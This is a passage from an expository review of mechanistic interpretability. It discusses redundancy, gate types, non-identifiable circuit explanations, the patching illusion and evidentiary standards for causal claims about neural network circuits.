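Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights, with negative slopes. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model (1 would be perfect). In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes. However, the units in the main experiment all had outputs that promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsehood, so the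 proportions may not apply more widely.

This is good evidence against a switch that turns on only after the core's signal falls below some level, but weaker evidence against backups in general. In the table above, C contributes nothing in the intact network, yet it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as B falls from 1 to 0. The contribution at the normal dose distinguishes a backup, where it is zero, from an active counterweight, where it is negative. An account of the model's ordinary behaviour can omit a backup, but it will be wrong if it omits an active counterweight.

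Cancellation also happens between whole layers in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured what each layer adds to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, layers tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, which suggests that the next layer responds directly to the one before it.

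The next layer almost completely cancelled some of the strongest directions in a layer's contribution and reinforced others. A feature may therefore have a large virtual weight to a distant layer but little net effect there, because an intervening layer removes most of its signal. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads in that model's indirect-object circuit.

### AND, OR and adding gates

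Searching for a circuit by both destroying and restoring activations can show how causes combine. As explained earlier, destroying activations reveals every input to an AND gate, and restoring them reveals every input to an OR gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute independently. It labels a connection AND if only the destroying search keeps it, OR if only the restoring search keeps it, and ADDER if both do.

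The scheme helps explain why some circuits are faithful but incomplete. A search for the smallest faithful circuit keeps one input to each OR gate and discards the others.

Chen and colleagues tested the labels on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one connection into an OR gate did very little damage. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and much more for ADDER gates. This is partly a consistency check, because similar interventions had produced the labels. A more informative finding is that the inputs to OR gates came almost entirely from heads with the same known role, while AND gates typically combined heads with different roles. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and some of these OR gates may be examples.

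The labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the destroying search keeps more, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections, so Chen and colleagues have both searches keep the same number. Gate types can also change with the input. The duplicate network behaves as an OR gate when A = 1 and as an ADDER when A = 0.4. Chen and colleagues say that any circuit is a combination of the three gates. This seems too strong, because none of the gates describes a neuron that cancels another or switches it off.

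Combining the two searches gave more complete circuits but no clear gain in faithfulness. Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same three gates and combined search.

### The cost of finding duplicates

The most thorough remedy is to ablate every possible set of components together. A network with n components has 2ⁿ subsets, far too many to test for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Testing every pair of those heads takes only 10,296 ablations per prompt, but if three heads can each do the same job, removing any two leaves the third. Testing every set of three takes another 487,344. A greedy search needs fewer ablations but can stop before it finds every duplicate. In the duplicate network, a search that starts with everything ablated would restore B, find that restoring C adds nothing, and leave C out.

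Gong and colleagues reduce the computation needed when researchers already know the main components. Their method measures each candidate's ablation effect with the main components present and again with them removed, then ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. With the three name movers as the main components, testing the other 141 heads takes 284 evaluations instead of a search over subsets. The method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only about 40%, so it mattered which heads were removed.

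This test is somewhat generous, since researchers originally identified the backups by ablating the name movers. A simpler measure, designed for this task and close to the original one, did slightly better at 97%. But adding the selected heads to the circuit reduced its measured incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, so these heads do matter. Conditional ablation can't easily find simultaneous duplicates, because if removing either B or C alone has no effect, the researcher has no evidence for which one to remove first.

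Restoring activations finds such duplicates, with roughly twice as much computation as a search in one direction. In the duplicate network, starting from A = 0, setting B to 1 raises D from 0 to 1, and so does setting C to 1. Restoring doesn't find a dormant backup, because the backup's normal activation is 0 and copying it into another run changes nothing. Mueller's broader suggestion, to inject high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones, does find it, but requires values that the component may never have on that input.

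Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, can also divide credit among components. A component's Shapley value is the change in output when it is restored, averaged over every order in which the components can be restored one at a time, starting with all of them ablated. In the duplicate network, whichever neuron is restored first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.5. When E = B − C and A changes from 0 to 1, B gets 1 and C gets −1, which shows that their effects cancel even though A's total effect on E is zero.

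The exact calculation needs the output for all 2ⁿ subsets. Researchers can average over a random sample of orders instead, but 1,000 orders for 144 heads still take about 144,000 runs per prompt. The averages also lose information, since each neuron gets 0.5 in both the duplicate and backup networks, although only the backup network has a neuron that does nothing in an ordinary run.

Halpern and Pearl's approach of combining interventions, as in the gunman example, can distinguish the backup network from the duplicate one. In the backup network, D depends on B if we hold C at its actual value of 0. In the duplicate network, holding C at its actual value of 1 hides B's effect. Early versions of their definition let us set C to 0 instead, and so count B as a cause. Halpern's later version allows only actual values, and treats B and C together as the cause. Both versions require finding the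 right variables to hold fixed, and with n − 1 other components there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets to choose from.

### Lesions in brains and chips

Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain region does by damaging it and observing what the animal can no longer do. Duplicates also undermine this inference, because an animal may lose one of two sufficient regions and still behave normally. The inference can also fail when the damage does remove a behavior. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) simulated an old computer chip running three video games and disabled its transistors one at a time. Disabling certain transistors stopped only one of the games, such as Donkey Kong. But those transistors perform small, general operations that aren't specific to that game, so it would be wrong to call them "Donkey Kong transistors".

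In *Causal Circuit Explanations of Behavior*, Alex Gomez-Marin (2017) objects more broadly that showing a neural circuit to be necessary and sufficient for a behaviour establishes that the behaviour depends on the circuit but doesn't explain the behaviour.

Experiments on artificial networks avoid several difficulties of lesion experiments on animals. A lesion may damage neighbouring tissue, the brain may reorganise over the following weeks, and researchers cannot return the animal to exactly the same state to try a different lesion. With a neural network, as McGrath and colleagues point out, researchers can read every variable at once. They can also run the same prompt with B removed, with C removed and with both removed. The weights stay fixed throughout, so any compensation follows from the network's existing equations.

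With these advantages, researchers can be certain what an intervention does and still be unsure what the result means. Jonas and Kording could also rerun their simulated chip exactly, but their single-transistor lesions were misleading.

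## Can the tests single out one circuit?

In statistics, a model is identifiable if data could in principle determine a single set of values for its parameters. Circuit explanations raise a similar issue because two different circuits may both pass every test a researcher applies, as happened with Drori's pruned circuits, which differed between random starting points. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is in networks small enough to list the candidate explanations.

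### Listing every explanation

Their main example is a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. A full explanation must specify which part of the network does the computation and which logic gates the neurons there implement. Researchers can look for either one first.

One strategy is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. The team tested every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that matched the activations of each neuron in these circuits. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

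One source of this ambiguity is that a gate outputs only 0 or 1, while a neuron can take many values. Consider a smaller, made-up network for XOR with inputs x and y:

P = ReLU(x + y)

Q = ReLU(2x + 2y − 1)

R = ReLU(3P − 2Q)

| Inputs equal to 1 | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

P is an OR gate if we count it as "on" from 1 upwards, and an AND gate if we count it as "on" only at 2. Q is ambiguous in the same way. Since XOR means "OR but not AND", we can read P as OR and Q as AND, or the other way round. Both readings fit every ordinary run of the network, but they differ on what each neuron does.

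### Matching an algorithm to a network

The other strategy is to choose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. This relies on causal abstraction, which treats the algorithm as a causal model with a few high-level variables. A map assigns a group of neurons to each variable and specifies which activations correspond to each of its values. Geiger and colleagues show that simplifying a network in this way consists of three operations: leaving out variables, merging variables, and merging a variable's values. For example, reading P as an OR gate merges the values 1 and 2 into "on".

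The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if interventions have matching effects at both levels. Researchers test this with interchange interventions, which apply the same patch to the algorithm and the network:

1. Choose a base input and a source input.
2. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give one variable the value it has on the source input.
3. Run the network on the base input, but give the neurons that represent this variable their activations from the source input.
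4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

The share of tests in which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

In the made-up network, we use a base input with neither x nor y on and a source input with one of them on. Copying P from the source gives P = 1 and Q = 0, so R = 3, which we count as 1 because it is above 0.5. If P is the OR gate, the algorithm also outputs 1, since OR is now on and AND is off. If P is the AND gate, the patch should make no difference, because AND is off for both inputs. The network's output changed, so the reading of P as the AND gate is wrong.

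P and Q have three possible values each, so interchange interventions can produce nine combinations. Reading P as OR and Q as AND predicts the output correctly for all nine. The reverse reading is correct only for the three that occur in ordinary runs. Interchange interventions can therefore distinguish the two readings, while recorded activity from ordinary runs cannot.

Interchange intervention tests don't always leave a single candidate. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on their XOR network. One computes "at least one input, but not both", and the other computes "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so the tests could not determine which algorithm the network uses or where in the network it is.

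Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, searched its last few layers, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these.

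Some of these counts are less alarming than they look. To pass the test, a circuit only had to compute XOR by itself, and two circuits that can both do this conflict only if somebody claims that each is the network's mechanism. The 159 mappings are more serious because they passed a much stricter test. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help enough. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity failed to single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that having one more node is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of an entirely different one.

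### Maps that do the work themselves

The map between algorithm and network also needs scrutiny. Early studies assigned each high-level variable its own neurons. A later method, distributed alignment search, trains a rotation of a layer's activations until some of the rotated coordinates behave like the variable under interchange interventions. Both methods use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

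Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that performs that task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer preserves all information about the input, and that suitable activations in any layer can produce any output. The network must also have enough neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

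The four-neuron network shows how this works. Suppose we care only about whether D is above 5, for A = 1, 2 and 3. The answers are no, yes and yes. Now consider an algorithm that checks whether A is even, and answers yes if it is even or if it equals 3. This gives the right answers, although nothing in the network checks whether A is even. We can nevertheless define a map that translates B and C into a value for "even" and a value for A:

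| Even | A | B | C | D | D above 5 | In ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Yes | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| No | 3 | 6 | 5 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | 1 | 4 | 1 | 8 | Yes | No |
| No | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | No | No |
| Yes | 3 | 6 | 4 | 17 | Yes | No |

With A = 2 as the base input and A = 1 as the source, patching the variable "even" gives the algorithm A = 2 with "even" set to no, so it answers no. The map translates this combination into B = 1 and C = 1, which makes D 3.5, so the network also answers no. The network and the algorithm agree on every other interchange intervention too, because we chose B and C in the last three rows to produce the answers we needed. The false algorithm passes because the table already contains the right activations. A rotation of B and C couldn't store such a table, since its only adjustable number is the angle.

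Sutter and colleagues found that trained maps can do something similar in practice. They used the indirect-object task on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the two names reappear in the same order or in reverse. Flexible nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size with random weights. They also matched it, less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. A model that can't do the task can't be using this algorithm to do it, so the map must have supplied much of the computation.

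Researchers could respond by restricting the maps, an option Sutter and colleagues discuss. Their results give it some support. In the largest model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas an eight-layer nonlinear map was almost perfect from the start. But they say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. There is also evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly, which a linear map could miss. The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers must either accept this risk or allow maps that can match almost anything.

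Testing on new inputs partly solves this problem. The nonlinear map no longer worked well when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The table above would also fail on a new input such as A = 4, because it has no row for it. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or use it on new inputs. A high score from an unrestricted map is therefore almost no evidence for an algorithm. The theorem does much less to weaken the evidence from a simple map that works on new inputs and fails on a random network.

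### The patching illusion

Linear maps can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied what happens when researchers patch a direction in a layer instead of whole neurons. Their simplest example has an input x and three hidden neurons:

H₁ = x

H₂ = 0

H₃ = x

output = 2H₂ + H₃

The output always equals x, and the signal travels through H₃. H₁ has no connection to the output, and H₂ is connected to it but never active.

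Suppose we copy activations from a run with x = 3 into a run with x = 1. Patching along a direction changes only the part of the activations that lies in that direction. If the direction gives equal weight to H₁ and H₂, the patch splits the difference of 2 in H₁ between them and adds 1 to each:

| What we patch | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H₃ | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
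| H₁ and H₂ as whole neurons | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The direction that mixes H₁ and H₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Patching the mixed direction has the same effect on the output as patching H₃, although neither H₁ nor H₂ carries the signal in an ordinary run. The patch transfers a difference from a neuron that can't affect the output to a neuron that can. Researchers can detect the problem by patching both neurons completely, which has no effect.

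Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Earlier work had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal about the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little. Distributed alignment search nevertheless found a direction in this MLP's neurons that appeared to carry the signal. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP made the preference slightly stronger.

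This layer leaves a lot of room for such directions. Its 3,072 neurons write to only 768 numbers in the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations have no effect on the output. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 passed the same checks. Patching it removed 140.7% of the preference, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. The figure was 127.5% without the part of the direction that the name mover heads can't read, and 123.6% when the researchers patched the entire stream. The residual stream is safer to patch because everything that earlier layers add at that position has to pass through it.

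Zhengxuan Wu and others replied to Makelov and colleagues in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group argued, among other things, that explanations found by distributed alignment search are useful because they still let researchers predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. This is a good defence of the method as a tool for control, but it doesn't establish that the model normally uses the direction the method finds. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that a feature can remain useful for control when the explanation of its role in the model is wrong.

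Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if we rotate the coordinates of the three-neuron layer, the suspicious direction can take over the role of H₃. It then carries the whole signal, while one of the other two coordinates is disconnected and the other is inactive. The toy network's behaviour fits both descriptions equally well, so calling H₃ the real route assumes that neurons are the right units.

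The case against the MLP direction in GPT-2 is stronger. A similar rotation there would have to combine the MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. The MLP might instead carry two signals about the name that cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because they expect to find such directions in every MLP between two components that exchange a signal. Their argument is convincing, but it depends on judgments about what is plausible in networks as well as on patching results.

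### One set of neurons, several sets of connections

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* reports a case in which additional tests narrowed the choice without completing it. The post is the fourth in a series called "Which Circuit is it?", which compares rival subcircuits of a toy network. It divides the network into a subcircuit and the remainder, and calculates four scores. Sufficiency and necessity come from the usual patching tests on the subcircuit, and the other two come from patching the remainder:

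- Completeness: clean activations in the remainder fail to restore the behaviour in a corrupted run.
- Independence: corrupted activations in the remainder leave the behaviour intact in a clean run.

Several subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only one set of neurons, number 34, had the highest scores for both completeness and independence. Changing the part of the network outside the circuit was therefore more informative than changing the circuit itself.

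The same neurons can be joined by different sets of connections, and all the leading versions of number 34 had identical scores. In some pairs, each version had a connection the other lacked, so neither was a simplified version of the other. Since every version contains the same neurons, they would tie if the scores depend only on which neurons' activations the experimenter swaps. Path patching might distinguish them, but the post instead proposes studying the network's parameters. The experiment used only four inputs, so it illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how often it occurs.

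### When different circuits do the same thing

These ties in small networks do not show whether the differences between circuits matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues investigated this with their 75 circuits for copying sequences of tokens. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by token frequency and added a control condition that mixed all four. For each of the five models, they ran the search three times per condition, with new sequences each time.

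In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band shared only slightly more connections than circuits from different bands, although the diagrams suggested that the models used different circuits for rare and common tokens. Even circuits from the same band often differed a great deal. In the largest model, two circuits from one band had on average 38.5% of their combined connections in common, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands.

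The researchers then tested whether the connections unique to one band helped that band more than the others. They added these connections to a core that appeared in all five conditions and measured how much accuracy improved on each band. Accuracy on the other bands improved 81% to 97% as much as on the band where the search had found the connections. Connections that looked specific to rare tokens therefore helped almost as much with common ones. In every model but the smallest, a core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also suggested that the models' internal representations were interchangeable across bands.

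Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many equivalent subgraphs each time. A control experiment supports this conclusion. They trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, ablations had confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The method found circuits that differed in both structure and function for these models, so it can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. The main result doesn't rule out very small differences between bands, or differences in individual features or token positions, which these circuits don't represent.

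Comparing two different models is harder because they have no connections in common. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all such networks, so the paper estimates equivalence from a sample:

1. Make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change how it does the task.
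2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's internal activations into another's.
3. Check how often a model is more similar to its own variant than to the other model.

If both models use the same algorithm, each should be closer to the other than to its own variant about half the time. The score, called congruity, is then 1. It is 0 if each model is always closer to its own variant.

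To check the method, the researchers wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its elements. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm. Congruity was high between transformers that used the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting. Congruity can therefore reflect partial similarity as well as complete equivalence.

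They also applied the method to the indirect-object task. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This is encouraging, but two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to particular GPT-2 models, and the researchers don't know why. They also relied on previously identified circuits to decide which components the test may alter. If a circuit omits something important, some variants will no longer do the task in the same way. Like distributed alignment search, the method assumes that the transformations are linear.

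### What survives when the explanation isn't unique

One response to these results is that non-uniqueness defeats the causal claim, because if several incompatible explanations pass the same tests, nobody has shown that any one of them is how the network works. Another is that researchers can still make a true claim about what all the successful explanations have in common. Which response is right depends on what the explanations disagree about.

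Some rival explanations make no conflicting claims about the network. Rescaling a neuron, for example, changes the numbers in a diagram but not the account of what causes what. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Other rivals, like the two readings of the made-up XOR network, predict different results for an experiment that nobody has run yet, and the sensible response is to run it.

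Redundancy is a different case. In the earlier network, B and C both copy A and either is enough to produce D, so a search could return A → B → D or A → C → D. Each circuit passes a test of sufficiency, but neither is a complete account. The statement that either route is enough is true, and it explains more than either diagram does.

So the second response seems right in many cases, provided the claim states what the equivalent explanations share and what evidence would count against it. The copying experiments come close to this standard because they identify a shared core and show that the method can detect separate mechanisms. A match found with an unrestricted map doesn't meet the standard, since every algorithm for the task would match equally well. Even a good result depends on choices the experiment doesn't test, such as the units or the type of map. Some researchers want papers to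 disclose these assumptions.

Accepting a class of explanations instead of a single circuit also gives up some detail. Someone who wants to edit one connection needs to know whether the model relies on it, and a single circuit diagram is poor evidence of this. Depending on the model, 57% to 82% of the connections in the core shared by all five conditions appeared in all three repeated searches, compared with 1% to 2% of the connections found in only one condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

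## What evidence should a causal claim about a circuit meet?

Researchers borrow standards for circuit explanations from other fields. Some want interpretability to work like biology, with many experiments that could each prove a claim wrong. Others draw on causal inference, statistics, mathematical proof or engineering. These standards guard against different mistakes, so a claim can meet one and fail another.

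### Claims that an experiment could refute

In 2020, Olah and colleagues thought interpretability resembled what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn had described as a field without a paradigm, where researchers don't agree on what to study or how to judge results. Some researchers wanted to judge interpretability methods with benchmarks and others with user studies, both of which measure whether a method is useful. Olah and colleagues suggested treating a network more like an organism in biology and making claims about it that an experiment could disprove. They thought circuits were small enough to investigate rigorously in this way, although a claim about a circuit covers much less than one about the whole model.

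Olah and colleagues' seven arguments about curve detectors illustrate this standard. The researchers thought such arguments met the standards of evidence in neuroscience, but those standards may not be very high, given how misleading lesion experiments were when Jonas and Kording tried them on a computer chip. Several tests can also share a weakness. In the extended network from earlier, neuron E passed both a sufficiency test and a necessity test at A = 2, but both results were misleading because the tests used the same single input.

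In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers rely too much on intuition and appealing pictures. One of their examples is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's answer. Adebayo and others (2018) replaced a network's weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same map. The maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that doesn't use the network.

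To show how researchers can strengthen a claim, Leavitt and Morcos start with a vague hypothesis about neurons that respond to a particular feature and improve it in steps:

1. These neurons are the "foundation" of the network's function. No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning here.
2. If such neurons are important, researchers should be able to find some. A search could fail, but a successful one wouldn't show that the network uses them.
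3. If the network needs them to be accurate, ablating them should lower its accuracy.
4. Ablating neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. If the network relies more on directions spread over many neurons, ablating those directions should do more damage.

The last version predicts where the damage will appear and roughly how large it will be, and includes a rival hypothesis with a different prediction. A comparable claim about the four-neuron network is that setting C to zero lowers D by 0, 4 and 10 when A is 1, 2 and 3. Any other changes in D would refute this claim, unlike the claim that "C matters", which is compatible with almost any result.

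Leavitt and Morcos also point out that ablation shows what a trained network loses without a neuron, but not whether the network had to learn that neuron. They trained networks while penalizing neurons for responding selectively to particular classes of image. The networks largely didn't need this selectivity, and reducing it sometimes improved performance. A circuit explanation usually claims only that one particular network relies on certain neurons, and ablation is a reasonable test of that.

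*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) considers hypotheses in causal and mechanistic research weakly to moderately falsifiable, more so than those in much other interpretability work. It argues that a falsifiable claim for debugging a model needs a stable causal unit, predictable intervention effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. The stable unit may be the hardest of these to provide, since repeated searches on the same model often find different circuits.

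### Pearl's three rungs

A falsifiable claim still needs the right kind of experiment. Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's causal ladder to match claims to evidence. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself support a claim on a higher one. Their main example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests, which a prompt called a jailbreak can get around.

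| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations correlate with refusal? | Researchers can predict refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change whether the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
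| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, what change would have caused refusal? | This change would have caused refusal on this prompt | The same change will work on other prompts |

The four-neuron network can illustrate the difference between the first two rungs. Suppose we add a neuron N = ReLU(A) whose output connects to nothing. When A is positive, N predicts D perfectly, but changing N has no effect on D.

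Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about specific activations. A network's computation is deterministic for a fixed input, so a researcher can rerun the jailbroken prompt with the proposed change and see whether the model refuses. If the output is sampled, the researcher can reuse the same random numbers. Similarly, a researcher can check in a single run that D would have been 6 at A = 2 if C had been 0.

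Counterfactuals are much harder to check when they concern concepts. To test whether a model would have refused if it had recognised a request as harmful, researchers must first decide which activations count as recognising harm and what to hold fixed when they change those activations.

A claim on a higher rung can also be less general. A counterfactual about one prompt may reveal less about how a model normally works than an average effect over thousands of prompts. Researchers therefore need to specify both the rung and the range of inputs the claim covers.

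In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. For example, researchers might run a patching experiment and conclude that a component "encodes" something, or that they have found "the circuit". Joshi and colleagues inferred the strength of each claim mostly from such words. They acknowledge that researchers may use these words by convention without intending the stronger meaning, so the result is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false conclusions.

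### Stating the assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) distinguish validation from identification, and want researchers to state their identification assumptions. A patching experiment shows what happened when researchers changed some activations. Identification assumptions are the further conditions that must hold for this result to establish that a particular mechanism is responsible.

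For activation patching, they list three such assumptions:

- Circuit completeness: the chosen components account for all the causal routes.
- Pathway exclusivity: patching doesn't activate parallel routes that are normally dormant.
- Metric sufficiency: the number that researchers measure captures the behaviour they want to explain.

The patching illusion described earlier violates the second assumption, because the patch sends a signal through a neuron that is normally inactive.

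Lin and Liu propose that every abstract should make clear whether a paper's claim is causal and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. The main text should have a numbered section of assumptions, with reasons to believe each one. Researchers should test each core assumption, show how the conclusions would change if it were false, or describe a finding that would count against it. They should also discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail. The proposal follows a convention in economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect normally explain what makes their evidence causal.

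Lin and Liu audited ten papers to show that interpretability lacks this convention. They selected the papers deliberately, and one person coded them. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some. Five clearly treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it, and three did so in part.

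A second audit covered 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. But its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have seen such a section in the main text. They also agreed only modestly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56 for the type of claim in the abstract and 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a validation score for an identification argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders.

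The audits may also understate how much testing researchers do under other names. Lin and Liu classify Wang and colleagues' original paper on the indirect-object circuit as having no falsifiability test. But Wang and colleagues ran a completeness test that showed the circuit was incomplete, and their prediction about repeated names could also have failed. Dedicated sections seem to be uncommon, but the audits are weak evidence that researchers leave their assumptions untested.

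### What changes when researchers can intervene freely?

One objection to this standard is that economists need identification assumptions because they often can't run the experiment they want. For example, ambitious people may be more likely to join a job-training scheme and also more likely to find work. Someone estimating the scheme's effect from ordinary records has to assume that the data account for such differences. They usually also assume that training one person doesn't affect another's prospects.

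Researchers who study neural networks rarely face these problems. An experimenter who sets B to 0 knows that no hidden factor determined that value, and separate runs of a fixed model don't affect each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that interpretability researchers can make exact observations, repeat experiments perfectly and intervene anywhere in the network with arbitrary precision.

| Assumption | When researchers can set any value |
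|---|---|
| No hidden factor influences both the cause and the outcome | Unnecessary for a value that the experimenter sets |
| One case does not affect another | Unnecessary for separate runs of a fixed model |
| The circuit includes every important route | Still necessary, but ablation can test it |
| The patch does not activate a dormant route | Still necessary, but path patching can help test it |
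| The score captures the behaviour | Still necessary |
| The neurons or features are suitable units | Still necessary |
| The result holds for other inputs | Still necessary, but researchers can try new inputs |

The objection is correct about the effect of a specific change on a specific input, which researchers can measure. That measurement doesn't show that the change reveals the model's normal mechanism. Researchers can test some of the remaining assumptions, but a large model has far too many combinations of components and inputs to check every one.

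The choice of units and score determines which interventions researchers make and what counts as success, so more experiments with the same units and score can't fully justify that choice. In the four-neuron network, for example, even a perfect measurement of D won't help someone interested in a different output.

A problem like confounding can also reappear when researchers manipulate concepts. Suppose they add a direction labelled "refusal" to a model's activations and the model refuses more often. The direction may also change politeness or some other property, and that change may be what causes the extra refusals. The researchers can know exactly which activations they changed without knowing which concept those activations represent.

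Lin and Liu anticipate part of the objection by asking researchers only to state their assumptions, not to use any particular method from economics. This weaker requirement is reasonable because readers need to know which assumptions remain untested. But a list of assumptions is of little use if researchers could have tested them and didn't.

### Statistical tests of circuits

Researchers usually estimate a circuit's score from a limited sample of prompts, so a good score may partly be luck. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, by Claudia Shi and others, treats claims about circuits as statistical hypotheses. Each test begins with a null hypothesis, a provisional assumption that researchers reject if the data would be sufficiently unlikely under it.

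Three of the tests assume that the circuit is ideal and look for evidence against this:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to get the better score. In the experiments, the probability could differ from one half by up to 0.1.
- Independence: without the circuit, the rest of the network gets scores that are statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
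- Minimality: removing an edge changes the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant edge usually would. To estimate the effect of an irrelevant edge, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from those. A circuit passes if they find no edge that fails this condition.

Two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for predicting variable names in Python documentation passed only minimality. The indirect-object circuit failed all three, as did a circuit for choosing a later year in sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19". The researchers could remove about half of the later-year circuit's edges without reducing its faithfulness.

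Passing these tests means only that the researchers didn't find enough evidence of a fault. With too few prompts, a poor circuit could pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

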